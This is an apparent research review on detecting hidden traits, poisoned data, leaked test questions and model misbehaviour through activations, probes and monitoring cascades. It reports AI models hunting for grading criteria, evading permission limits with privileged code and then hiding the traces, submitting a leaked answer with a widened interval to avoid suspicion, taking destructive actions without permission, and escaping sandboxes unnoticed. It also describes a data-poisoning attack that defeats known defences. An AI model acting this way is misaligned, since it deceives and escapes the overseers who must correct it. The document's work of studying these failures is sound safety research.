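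A possible reason is that the trait affects the numbers through accidental connections in the model's weights. When Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights shared by teacher and student, students picked up the preference 1.9 times as strongly in Gemma and 1.3 times as strongly in Llama. If this explanation is right, a list of numbers from an owl-loving model might not activate anything like a feature for owls.

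Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results for whole datasets in *From Data to Behavior*. Before training the model on a dataset, they average its activations at the last token of each example, multiply the average by a constant α, and add the result to the model's activations while it answers questions. If the model begins to favour pandas, they predict that training on the data will have the same effect. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

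| Favourite | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The method got the direction right in three cases and badly wrong for New York. The results also make the predictions look better than they are, because the researchers tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. A developer who hasn't yet trained the model wouldn't know which value to use. Every example in each dataset carried the trait, and the researchers left finding individual bad examples in mixed data to future work.

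Most of the evidence on finding individual examples concerns gradients. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena et al., 2026) ranked number lists with the EK-FAC approximation to influence functions. When the trait was a preference for dogs, training Qwen2.5-3B on only the highest-ranked 10% of tokens had the same effect as training it on all the data. Rankings of whole examples were much less reliable, and with OLMo 3 7B they hardly worked except for dogs. The strongest method overall was to find the tokens on which teacher models with different favourite animals would disagree, but a developer who doesn't suspect a particular trait won't have such models to compare.

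Weckbecker and colleagues suggest that projecting each example onto the direction the student learns, as with persona vectors, would take less compute, but they did not test this. Researchers disagree about whether such a direction always exists. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) treats ordinary subliminal learning as the student learning a single direction from the teacher. Hadley and Gultepe found this only when they created the teacher's preference by adding a direction, not when they used a written instruction.

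Two other methods try to name an unknown trait without using activations. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for the instruction that the teacher received, and reliably recover text that names the trait. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, fine-tune the same model separately on several datasets from one teacher and compare the changes in its weights. Their estimate of the trait's direction is proportional to

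S⁻¹ Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average change and S describes how much the changes vary between datasets. Suppose the average change is 5 along a direction for coding skill, with a variance of 5 because some datasets contain more code than others. Along the trait's direction it is only 1, but with a variance of 0.01 because every dataset carries the trait about equally. Dividing by the variance gives 1 for coding and 100 for the trait. When the researchers exaggerated the resulting direction, the model mentioned the teacher's favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions.

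An attacker can use a similar effect deliberately. In one example from *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a model to love the United Kingdom and to answer ordinary requests concisely, then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the country. Other models trained on the remaining answers still became pro-British. Unlike the number lists, this data worked across model families. None of 11 defences reliably stopped the attack, including one that gave an LLM judge a full description of the attack and its target, and another that used a second model to reword every answer.

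The defences included activation clustering and spectral signatures, but Draganov and colleagues applied them to vectors from a separate sentence-embedding model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the activations of the model being trained would have revealed more. The attack depends on the share of poisoned data, unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000, so mixing in more clean data should weaken the attack. Auditing the model after training sometimes revealed it.

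### Exact search for leaked test questions

With leaked test questions, the developer at least knows what to look for. The usual check is to search the training corpus for exact copies of parts of each question. Scanning trillions of tokens for every question would be slow, so search engines prepare an index first. One kind, a suffix array, lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. For the sentence "the cat sat on the mat", the order is:

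1. cat sat on the mat
2. mat
3. on the mat
4. sat on the mat
5. the cat sat on the mat
6. the mat

Every occurrence of a phrase is now in one block. To find each end of the block for "the", a program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain that end, and repeats. This takes only about 43 steps per end, even for a corpus of 5 trillion tokens, about the size that the search engine infini-gram indexed in 2024. The number of positions in the block is the number of times the phrase occurs.

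*Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses a compressed relative of the suffix array, the FM-index, to check 24 benchmarks for contamination. It takes every 50-character piece of a test question, starting at each word, and computes

η = (pieces found in the corpus) / (all pieces)

It classifies a question as clean if η is below 20%, dirty if it is at least 80%, and suspicious in between. Suppose a question has 300 characters and each word takes up six, including the space, which gives 42 pieces. If the corpus contains an exact copy of the question, η is 100%. If the copy has one different word in the middle, about nine pieces no longer match, η falls to 79%, and the question counts as suspicious. If every eighth word is different, no piece matches and the question counts as clean. The question also counts as clean if the corpus contains only a translation of it.

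Exact search reliably finds literal copies but is nearly useless for paraphrases. A model that has seen a reworded test question may still have an advantage, and *LogitTrace* (2025) cites evidence that reworded and translated questions can affect test results.

### Can activations recognise a question the model has seen?

Outsiders usually can't search a company's training data, so researchers have also tried to detect contamination by examining the model itself. Many of these methods use the probabilities the model gives to the words of a question, assuming that they will be higher for text it was trained on. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that these signals can be weak in modern models. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tests ten detectors by training models on half of a benchmark's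 questions and holding out the other half. It finds that later reinforcement learning can conceal the contamination.

LogitTrace follows how a model's prediction develops from layer to layer, and is meant to detect memorised questions even after someone has reworded them. It could show that the model has probably seen a question, but it wouldn't find the document that contained it.

To find leaked test questions, a developer could compare the activations on each question with those on every training document. No published study seems to compare this approach with exact search or dense embeddings on the same set of leaked questions. The nearest evidence is discouraging, because BM25 was much better than comparing activations at tracing Yu and colleagues' invented facts. Like those facts, many test questions contain distinctive names or numbers that survive rewording. A more sensible first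 choice is therefore exact search, followed by BM25 and dense embeddings, with an LLM judge to check the closest matches.

Features may be more useful for noticing that a dataset is contaminated. Bhalla and colleagues found that Dolci teaches a model to recognise benchmarks. That would give a developer a good reason to run an exact search for leaked test questions, though it doesn't prove that any had leaked.

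## What have AI developers found in their own models' transcripts?

Most of the evidence so far comes from open models, public datasets or faults that researchers planted. AI developers also search their own models' transcripts, but they publish only part of what they find. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives one of the most detailed accounts. While training the model, Anthropic used SAE features to monitor reinforcement-learning transcripts, which it had not done on this scale before.

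### Monitoring a model during training

Anthropic trained an SAE on a version of the model from partway through training, using a layer about two thirds of the way into the network. It then chose features for a list of concepts, including reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. The researchers identified these features using contrastive pairs that an automated program built for the concepts. They also added features that had stood out when they investigated individual transcripts.

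The monitoring had five steps:

1. A program periodically sampled transcripts from training.
2. For each transcript, it calculated the maximum strength of each chosen feature.
3. It flagged the transcript if this maximum was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set, which served as a reference.
4. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters, and the researchers dropped those in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason. For example, the model might have been reading about deception, or writing lines for a deceptive character.
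5. The researchers filtered the remaining clusters for concerning behaviour and read the worst ones themselves.

The threshold is relative, so the program flags some transcripts even when nothing is wrong. Suppose a deception feature exceeds a strength of 4 in 1% of the calibration transcripts. If the new transcripts are similar, it will exceed 4 in about 1% of them too. Each additional feature or turn adds more flags. Ten independent features would flag about 10% of transcripts and 50 would flag about 40%, although related features tend to be active together, which would lower these figures. Anthropic doesn't report how many features it used, how many transcripts it flagged or how many of the flags were false alarms. But a threshold this low can only narrow the search, so it is mostly Claude, and then people, who separate bad behaviour from harmless mentions of it by reading the text.

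The system card describes three of the many transcripts the monitoring found. In one, the model searched the file system for anything related to how its work would be scored, and eventually found the grading criteria. A feature for strategic manipulation was active during the search. In another, the model could not complete a task in a web browser with the tools it had, so it used the computer's application finder to run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). Features for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security were active as it did so.

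In the third transcript, the model had to delete some files, but a bug in the training task left it without a deletion tool. The model emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active while it considered this plan. Someone reading the transcript might see only a sensible workaround. Anthropic was concerned that training would reward the model for ignoring an implied restriction even though it represented doing so as morally wrong, which could lead to broader misbehaviour, as in emergent misalignment.

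An LLM judge could probably have found the first two cases, because the commands are in the text. Anthropic doesn't compare its method with a judge reading the same transcripts, so it isn't clear how many cases could be found only by using activations. The company fixed some of the training problems it found through monitoring, but it never used feature activations directly as a training signal.

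### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe an activation in a few paragraphs of ordinary text instead of a list of feature strengths. An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an estimate of the activation, ĥ. Training minimises the average reconstruction error:

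L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor gets information about h only through the text, so a description has to be specific to the activation to score well. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

This goal doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. In principle, the two models could develop a private code. To discourage this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbaliser to produce summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. They also added a penalty during reinforcement learning to keep the descriptions readable. They measured the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

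FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. Training on summaries typically produced an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions still contain false details. For instance, when a text mentions a dynasty, a description may name a king who does not appear in the text. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and check them in other ways.

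One check is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a man who grabs a carrot, and the description at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, changed related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. The model changed its rhyme about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house". This supports an imperfect causal link between the descriptions and what the model writes.

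Because the descriptions are text, a developer can search them by keyword. To investigate why Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in the wrong language, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched the descriptions from five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, for references to languages. They found that the model represented the language it would switch to well before it began writing in that language. In one transcript, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced vodka with champagne, so the mention of vodka was not necessary for the switch.

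In training transcripts from Mythos Preview, NLAs also revealed unwritten reasoning about how the model's work would be graded. In another test, AI agents investigated the model from Anthropic's auditing game, which has a hidden objective. Agents with an NLA were better at finding the cause of the model's behaviour than agents without one, and could succeed without access to the training data. An NLA can therefore sometimes replace a search of the training corpus, but it doesn't identify the documents responsible.

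### Two cover-ups

Anthropic used SAE features and a verbaliser to examine two transcripts in which earlier versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then hid what they had done. Both came from employees' sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Anthropic says such cases were rare and did not appear in the final version.

In one session, the model needed to edit files but lacked permission. After a long search for workarounds, it found a way to insert code into a configuration file that would run with privileges it was not supposed to have. It wrote the code to disable itself after running, and added a comment saying this would keep later comparisons of the files clean. Although that explanation is plausible, a feature for strategic manipulation was active during the clean-up, and the verbaliser described the clean-up as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

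In the other session, the model was working on a data task, and the user had told it not to read certain database records because they contained the answer. While debugging an unrelated problem, the model ran a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted the leaked number without mentioning this, and widened its confidence interval to make the result look less suspicious. In its written reasoning, it aimed for an interval that was "tight but not implausibly tight".

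Here the activations helped establish when the misconduct began. No concerning features were active when the model wrote the search query, which suggests that the leak was an accident. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. Features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active when the model chose the interval. A text-based monitor could have caught the deception from the model's reasoning, but it would have found it harder to tell whether the original search was deliberate.

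Neither case shows that activations are good at finding cover-ups, because Anthropic does not say how it found the two transcripts. The evidence of intent in the first transcript is also less certain than it looks, because a concealment feature might be active on any code that deletes its own traces, including a harmless script that removes temporary files. Comparing the feature's strength in the transcript with its strength on such scripts would show how well it indicates intent.

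### When features for wrongdoing are misleading

Strong activity in a feature for wrongdoing doesn't always mean the model is about to do something wrong. In another Claude Code session, a user asked Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model reported that it lacked the credentials, and the user replied that it had done this before. The model then searched the file system for credentials and tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature for unsafe and risky code was most active when the model suggested tools for reading that memory.

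Anthropic reran the session, adding this feature's direction to the activations in some runs and subtracting it in others. Strongly amplifying the feature made the model search for credentials less often, because it more often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. Subtracting the direction also reduced the searches, but the model then did the task by ordinary means. The feature seems to represent both the risky action and the fact that it is bad. A high activation may come just before a refusal, so a reviewer has to read what the model did next.

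The opposite error is a bigger problem for monitoring. Anthropic studied cases in which the model took destructive actions without permission, such as deleting files the user had not asked it to delete or changing a live database in response to a question. It used emotion vectors, which are directions found by comparing activations on stories about characters with different emotions. Adding the vectors for feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while adding those for frustration and paranoia had the reverse effect.

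The same pattern appeared in unaltered transcripts. On average, positive emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before harmless continuations, and vectors for careful, rigorous character traits were less active. Anthropic reports that many of the unwanted actions involved little apparent reflection. A monitor that checks only for guilt, deception or malice could therefore miss a model that deletes something important without considering the risk.

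### Does the model represent its situation as a test?

Evaluation awareness matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports the same concern at OpenAI, whose newer models can often tell when they are being tested. Text-based monitoring finds this awareness only if the model mentions it. Anthropic therefore used its verbaliser to look for unspoken awareness in automated behavioural audits, in which another AI system puts the model through invented scenarios.

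An LLM judge first removed scenarios that mentioned evaluation, testing or monitoring. Anthropic then applied the verbaliser at the marker that opens each of the model's turns, where the model often stores information about its upcoming response. A grader checked whether the verbaliser's description suggested a test, and separately whether the model's response or reasoning identified the scenario as a test.

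| Result for each turn in the audits | Share |
|---|---|
| No sign of evaluation awareness | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous | 9.4% |
| Evaluation awareness, spoken or unspoken | 7.6% |

In most of the turns in the last group, the model did not mention its awareness. For comparison, Anthropic examined about 2,700 turns in 465 transcripts from internal use of Claude Code. Seven turns (roughly 0.3%) showed signs of awareness, and the model did not mention it in any of them.

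The difference is large but has more than one possible explanation. In one audit scenario, the model played a shopping assistant on an illegal marketplace, and the user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. Almost any reader would suspect a test. The verbaliser's training began with summarising text, so its output may sometimes describe how artificial the conversation looks rather than what the model represents about its situation. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, making a test more realistic lowered the readings, but it would also make the test look less artificial to someone reading only the text. A text-only comparison on the same transcripts would show how much the verbaliser adds.

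The coding transcripts are also an imperfect comparison because they mostly lack the high stakes of the audits. Anthropic acknowledges that false readings could be more common in high-stakes conversations with real users.

Anthropic also built a simple probe from pairs of prompts that described the same situation, where only one prompt in each pair presented it as a test. The probe was noisy, and its scores correlated only weakly with the verbaliser's readings. This may be because explicit statements such as "this is a test" produce different activations from a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested.

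The company was more confident about transcripts that both methods clearly flagged, and published four examples in which the probe's activity was in the top 5%. Agreement is weaker evidence when there are many turns to choose from, because even if the two methods were unrelated, both would flag up to about 0.4% of turns by chance (5% of 7.6%).

Unspoken awareness was especially common in certain scenarios, including those where the model was threatened with shutdown or had a lot of autonomy when the stakes were high. Anthropic found no obvious difference between the model's alignment scores on these scenarios and on others. This is mildly reassuring, but the scenarios differed in many other ways, so the comparison could easily miss an effect of awareness on behaviour.

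### What the activations found first

The next table separates the cases that activations brought to the researchers' attention from those in which they helped to explain something already known.

| Finding | First sign | What activations added |
|---|---|---|
| Search for grading criteria | An SAE feature | Flagged the transcript |
| Shell commands run through the application finder | Two SAE features | Flagged the transcript |
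| Files emptied because of a missing tool | An SAE feature | Flagged a possible problem with a training task |
| Unspoken evaluation awareness | Descriptions of activations | Provided the main evidence |
| Replies in the wrong language | The replies | Led researchers to faulty training data |
| Unauthorised destructive actions | The actions | Suggested why the model did not stop |
| The two cover-ups | Not reported | Provided evidence of intent |

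The first three findings are the best evidence that developers can use features to discover misbehaviour in practice, but they are fairly minor. The more serious cases in the table come from the second use or have no reported origin.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) described how this work fits into the company's safety case for Mythos Preview. Before training, Anthropic checked the tasks for ways to cheat, and found and fixed numerous problems. It then monitored the reinforcement-learning transcripts, and used the same monitoring tools to filter the data for supervised fine-tuning. This turned up reward hacking and cases in which the model gave itself more access after being blocked. Anthropic found no clear deception aimed at anything other than completing the task. It took some further reassurance from examining the internals of recent models, but called the amount of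 this work "limited".

Text search was also better than activations at tracing some of the misbehaviour to its source. Anthropic took transcripts in which the trained model had misbehaved, cut them off just before the bad action, and had both the pretrained and the final model continue them. Cheating on tasks and doing more than the user had asked increased most between the two models. Anthropic struggled to link these changes to particular features, partly because a feature's effect often changed during training. But in some cases, searching for key phrases or commands from the bad behaviour turned up training examples that had rewarded something very similar.

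Later cards still report both kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes monitoring of the model's use inside the company. The monitoring caught occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. Together these made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, similar to the rate for the earlier Mythos 5, and all were aimed at finishing the user's task. The card's summary attributes these findings to internal monitoring and doesn't mention activations. Analyses of the model's internals appear in a section on the reliability of the alignment assessment, which suggests that Anthropic uses them mainly to check whether its other tests are trustworthy.

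### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI relied first on a language model to read transcripts. AI News reports in *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* that a GPT-5.4 monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions by coding agents inside the company and flagged problems within 30 minutes. It found every incident that employees had reported and others they had missed. The most common problems were circumventing restrictions, deception and hiding uncertainty, each found in less than 1% of traffic. The monitor found no scheming or sabotage. These results set a high standard for activation-based search, because an LLM judge reading the text had already found the same broad kinds of misbehaviour that Anthropic reported.

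By October 2026, OpenAI was using activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) calls this "Layer 0" and lists the later layers as a model that reviews transcripts, an agent that investigates them, an automated investigation and finally a human response. According to *Rogue AI Agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the probes check the model's activations at every token it writes and pass on concerning signals for closer examination. OpenAI's system has the same general structure as Anthropic's monitoring of training transcripts, but uses probes instead of SAE features.

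Google DeepMind's interpretability team also turned towards practical problems. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved away from trying to completely reverse-engineer models. By January 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had each described probe systems, but *AI Safety at the Frontier* points out that these look for misuse by users. They aren't comparable to a search for a model's own misbehaviour.

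### Less informative reasoning

Written reasoning has made transcripts much easier to search, because models often state what they are trying to do, but it may become less useful. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before release and tracks how easily a monitor could catch them misbehaving. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's accompanying *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have one advanced AI agent review another's actions and written reasoning.

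*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. It also reports that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words.

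In another test, AISI told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can access. The monitor could read only their actions, not their reasoning. In the sandbox with the weakest protection, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of trials, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all trials. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

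In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) gives similar reasons for a change of direction by Anthropic's interpretability team. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The team now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

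Lindsey also describes a growing need to investigate incidents after they happen. Claude and other AI systems have used cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was trying to do and what in its situation influenced it, but the transcript may not show either. Anthropic's investigation of cybersecurity incidents involved 481 million transcripts, according to Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026).

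The weakening of text-based monitors does not show that activations would do better. Goodfire's work provides some more direct evidence, although it studied open models, not a developer's own logs. The researchers found a direction for reward hacking by taking the difference between average activations on simple, artificial coding examples. The passages of ordinary web text that most activated this direction included one about computers designed to do well on speed tests instead of being fast in general use. The direction is therefore less likely to track only an accidental property of the coding examples.

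Probes for reward hacking caught cases that language models had missed when reading the agents' reasoning, and also worked on data unlike their training examples. Goodfire develops such probes commercially, so independent tests would be useful. The task was also much easier than searching for rare misbehaviour, because the researchers counted reward hacking in 50 to 96% of attempts across three open models and three benchmarks. The rates were this high partly because they included behaviour such as reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution. False positives matter far less at those rates than in logs where fewer than one completion in 10,000 shows a problem.

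## What does it cost at scale, and how do live pipelines cut the cost?

The compute needed to search by activations depends mainly on whether the activations already exist. A model computes them for every token while answering a user, so a detector that reads them at that moment adds very little compute. A new training corpus or last year's logs usually have no saved activations, so the search has to begin by running all the text through a reader model.

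### Reading a training corpus

A model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads, a multiplication and an addition. With N parameters and D tokens, the total is

operations ≈ 2ND

An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 1.6 × 10²² operations to read a trillion tokens. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can sustain about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on such work, roughly 40% of its theoretical maximum, so the job would take about 11,000 H100-hours. At $2.50 an hour, that costs $28,000, or 2.8 cents per million tokens.

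The price of a one-year H100 rental contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At the October 2026 prices, the job would cost $30,000 to $39,000.

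For Olmo 3's pool of 9 trillion tokens, the $28,000 becomes $250,000, which is still modest compared with the cost of training. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so running an 8-billion-parameter reader over the training data of a 32-billion-parameter model adds about 8% to the compute.

A program can save more by running the model only up to the layer it needs. The SAE that Goodfire trained for Rakuten uses layer 12 of the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Stopping there would use about three eighths of the computation of a full pass and cut the cost to around $10,000.

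A search needs only the SAE's encoder, and the computation this adds depends on the SAE's size. Encoding a 4,096-entry activation into 65,536 features takes about 5.4 × 10⁸ operations, which adds 3% to the reader's computation. With 2.1 million features, the number in OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4o, the encoder would use about as much computation as the reader. With 34 million, it would use 17 times as much.

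### What to keep

Storage can cost more than computation. At two bytes per number, an activation with 4,096 entries takes about 8 kilobytes, and a trillion activations take about 8 petabytes. Storing only the active features takes much less space, because each one needs only four bytes for its feature number and two for its strength.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports a cost of less than $10 a month to store 414 gigabytes of datasets and activations. The table applies that rate to a trillion tokens, assuming documents of 1,000 tokens, each with 2,000 different features active somewhere in the text.

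| What the developer keeps | Size | Storage cost per month, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Every activation from one layer | 8,200 terabytes | $200,000 |
| 100 active features for each token | 600 terabytes | $14,500 |
| Maximum strength of each active feature in a document | 12 terabytes | $290 |
| Average activation for each document | 8 terabytes | $200 |

Storing every activation for a month could cost seven times as much as recomputing them, so it makes sense to store pooled records of the whole corpus and recompute the full activations only for the few documents that a search returns.

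### The price of an LLM judge

GLM-5.3 Flash, one of the LLM judges that Alfano and colleagues tested, costs 13.5 cents per million input tokens from CloudGPU and 2.9 cents from the cheapest alternative, according to *CloudGPU API Pricing*, a price list from November 2026. Reading a trillion tokens with it would cost $135,000 at the first price or $29,000 at the second, which is about what the 8-billion-parameter reader costs. Another of the judges, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, has a lowest listed price of 0.6 cents, or $6,000 for the corpus, although a provider might not offer that price for such a large job.

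Large models can be this cheap because many of them use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3.6 35B A3B, for example, has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. By the formula above, reading a million tokens with it should cost about 1 cent, which matches its lowest listed price. A developer could use a model like this as the reader too.

For one question, a cheap LLM judge may cost no more than building an index of features. The index is cheaper when there are many questions. Asking 20 questions at different times would cost about $580,000 with GLM-5.3 Flash at its lower price, because the model would have to read the corpus 20 times. The index costs about $28,000 to build once, plus a small amount for each query. A judge can answer several questions in one reading, but only if the developer thinks of them all beforehand.

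### Scoring text while the model writes it

The compute savings are far greater when the activations already exist. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a probe on Llama 3.3 70B needs about 16,000 operations per token, compared with 16 billion for a separate 8-billion-parameter judge. They therefore claim that probes reduce compute by a factor of about a million.

That factor applies only during the conversation, when the 70-billion-parameter model is already running and the probe adds almost no computation. Running the model again later just for the probe takes 140 billion operations per token, nearly nine times as many as the 8-billion-parameter judge.

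Calculating SAE features during a conversation also adds little computation. Jiang and colleagues' SAE for Llama 3.3 70B would add about 0.8% to the model's computation. If an SAE uses the ReLU function, a program can calculate just the few features being monitored. If it instead keeps only the K largest feature strengths, the program has to calculate all of them to find the largest.

### Questions that come up later

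A developer who thinks of a question after the conversations have ended needs either stored features or a second pass through the text. Suppose the 18 billion messages sent to ChatGPT each week in 2025 averaged 500 tokens, including the replies. A second pass through one week would cover 9 trillion tokens and cost about $250,000 with an 8-billion-parameter reader. If the question required activations from the model that wrote the replies, and that model had 70 billion parameters, the pass would cost about $2.2 million.

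Pooled records avoid the second pass but limit the questions a developer can ask. An average can hide a single strong instance, and a maximum doesn't show how long the property lasted. Neither record shows where in the turn the property appeared, or whether two features were active on the same token.

Averages of raw activations are more flexible than they look. For a linear probe w and a turn of n tokens,

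w·x̄ = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ

where x̄ is the average activation. The probe gives the same average score whether it runs on every token or only on x̄. A developer who keeps one average per turn can therefore apply any linear probe of this kind years later, including one for a concept nobody had thought of at the time. This doesn't work for maximum scores, or for an ordinary SAE, which sets negative values to zero at each token before any averaging. Der and colleagues' turn-averaged SAE avoids the problem because it takes the average as its input.

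Stored records also go out of date. A new model has different activations and needs a new SAE, whose feature number 5,000 is unrelated to feature 5,000 in the old one. Using one fixed reader for all the logs keeps the records comparable, but the developer then has to run the extra pass.

The privacy risk may matter more than the price of storage. A table of features makes it easy to list everyone who discussed an illness, a pregnancy or a political opinion, even if the text itself has been deleted. Stored features and activations also preserve much of the text's content. In Der and colleagues' tests, Claude could usually pick the right turn out of ten when given only that turn's features, and the verbalisers that Anthropic uses turn a raw activation into a written description. A developer who deletes a conversation should therefore also delete its features and activations. McKenzie and colleagues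 also warn that detectors for sensitive attributes, such as users' vulnerabilities, could make manipulation or surveillance easier.

Keeping only the scores for a few chosen concepts reduces this risk, but then answering a new question requires the original text. Keeping features for a limited time, or for a random sample of conversations, would be a compromise. A sample works well for common behaviour but is likely to miss rare cases.

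### How a cascade saves money

In a cascade, a cheap detector screens everything and an expensive one reads only what the first flags. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, calculate the average cost per text as

C = C₁ + f·C₂

where C₁ is the cost of the cheap detector, C₂ is the cost of the expensive one, and f is the share of harmless texts that the cheap detector passes on. They ignore the harmful texts because these make up a negligible share of real traffic.

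The researchers wanted to reduce the compute used by Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, language models trained to detect attempts to get dangerous information out of Claude, such as instructions for making biological weapons. The original version added 23.7% to the compute needed to run Claude, according to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

A probe that adds almost no compute did about as well as a separate classifier that uses 2% of the main model's compute. Retraining only the main model's last layer did about as well as a separate classifier that uses 25%. Using either the probe or the retrained layer to screen text for a classifier as large as the main model cut total compute more than tenfold, with no significant loss of accuracy. The exact compute figures are confidential, so the researchers used illustrative ones, such as 0.1% of the main model's compute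 for a probe.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described a version built for real traffic in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026). They first tried a cascade of two language models. The smaller model used about a third as much compute as the larger one and passed about 10% of the traffic on to it. If the larger model's compute is 1, the formula gives 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first stage used more than three quarters of that total.

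They then replaced the smaller model with a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model being protected. The first stage now took almost no compute and passed on only 5.5% of the traffic, so the total fell to about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier figure. This is consistent with the measured saving.

| System | Compute (previous generation = 100) | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|
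| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by a language model | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model. Its refusal rate comes from a month of scoring real traffic without affecting the responses. By April 2026, Anthropic was also using probe classifiers to monitor Claude Mythos Preview for three categories of cyber misuse, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the model's system card.

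The expensive classifier doesn't simply overrule the probe. The final score is a weighted sum:

z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

The probe and the classifier together did better than either alone because they make different mistakes. On attempts to get around the safeguards, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the classifier's than another language model's scores did.

The training method also matters for anyone who wants to find the harmful part of a long transcript. Each training label applies to a whole exchange, although the harm may begin halfway through. An ordinary probe would learn to treat the harmless opening as half suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and weight the error at each position t by

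w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₖ/τ)

where z̄_t is the averaged score and τ is a constant, which they set to 1. If the opening scores −2 and the harmful part scores 3, each position in the harmful part counts about 148 times as much as one in the opening. In a harmless exchange, most of the weight goes to the places where the probe is most confident of harm, so training penalises false alarms heavily.

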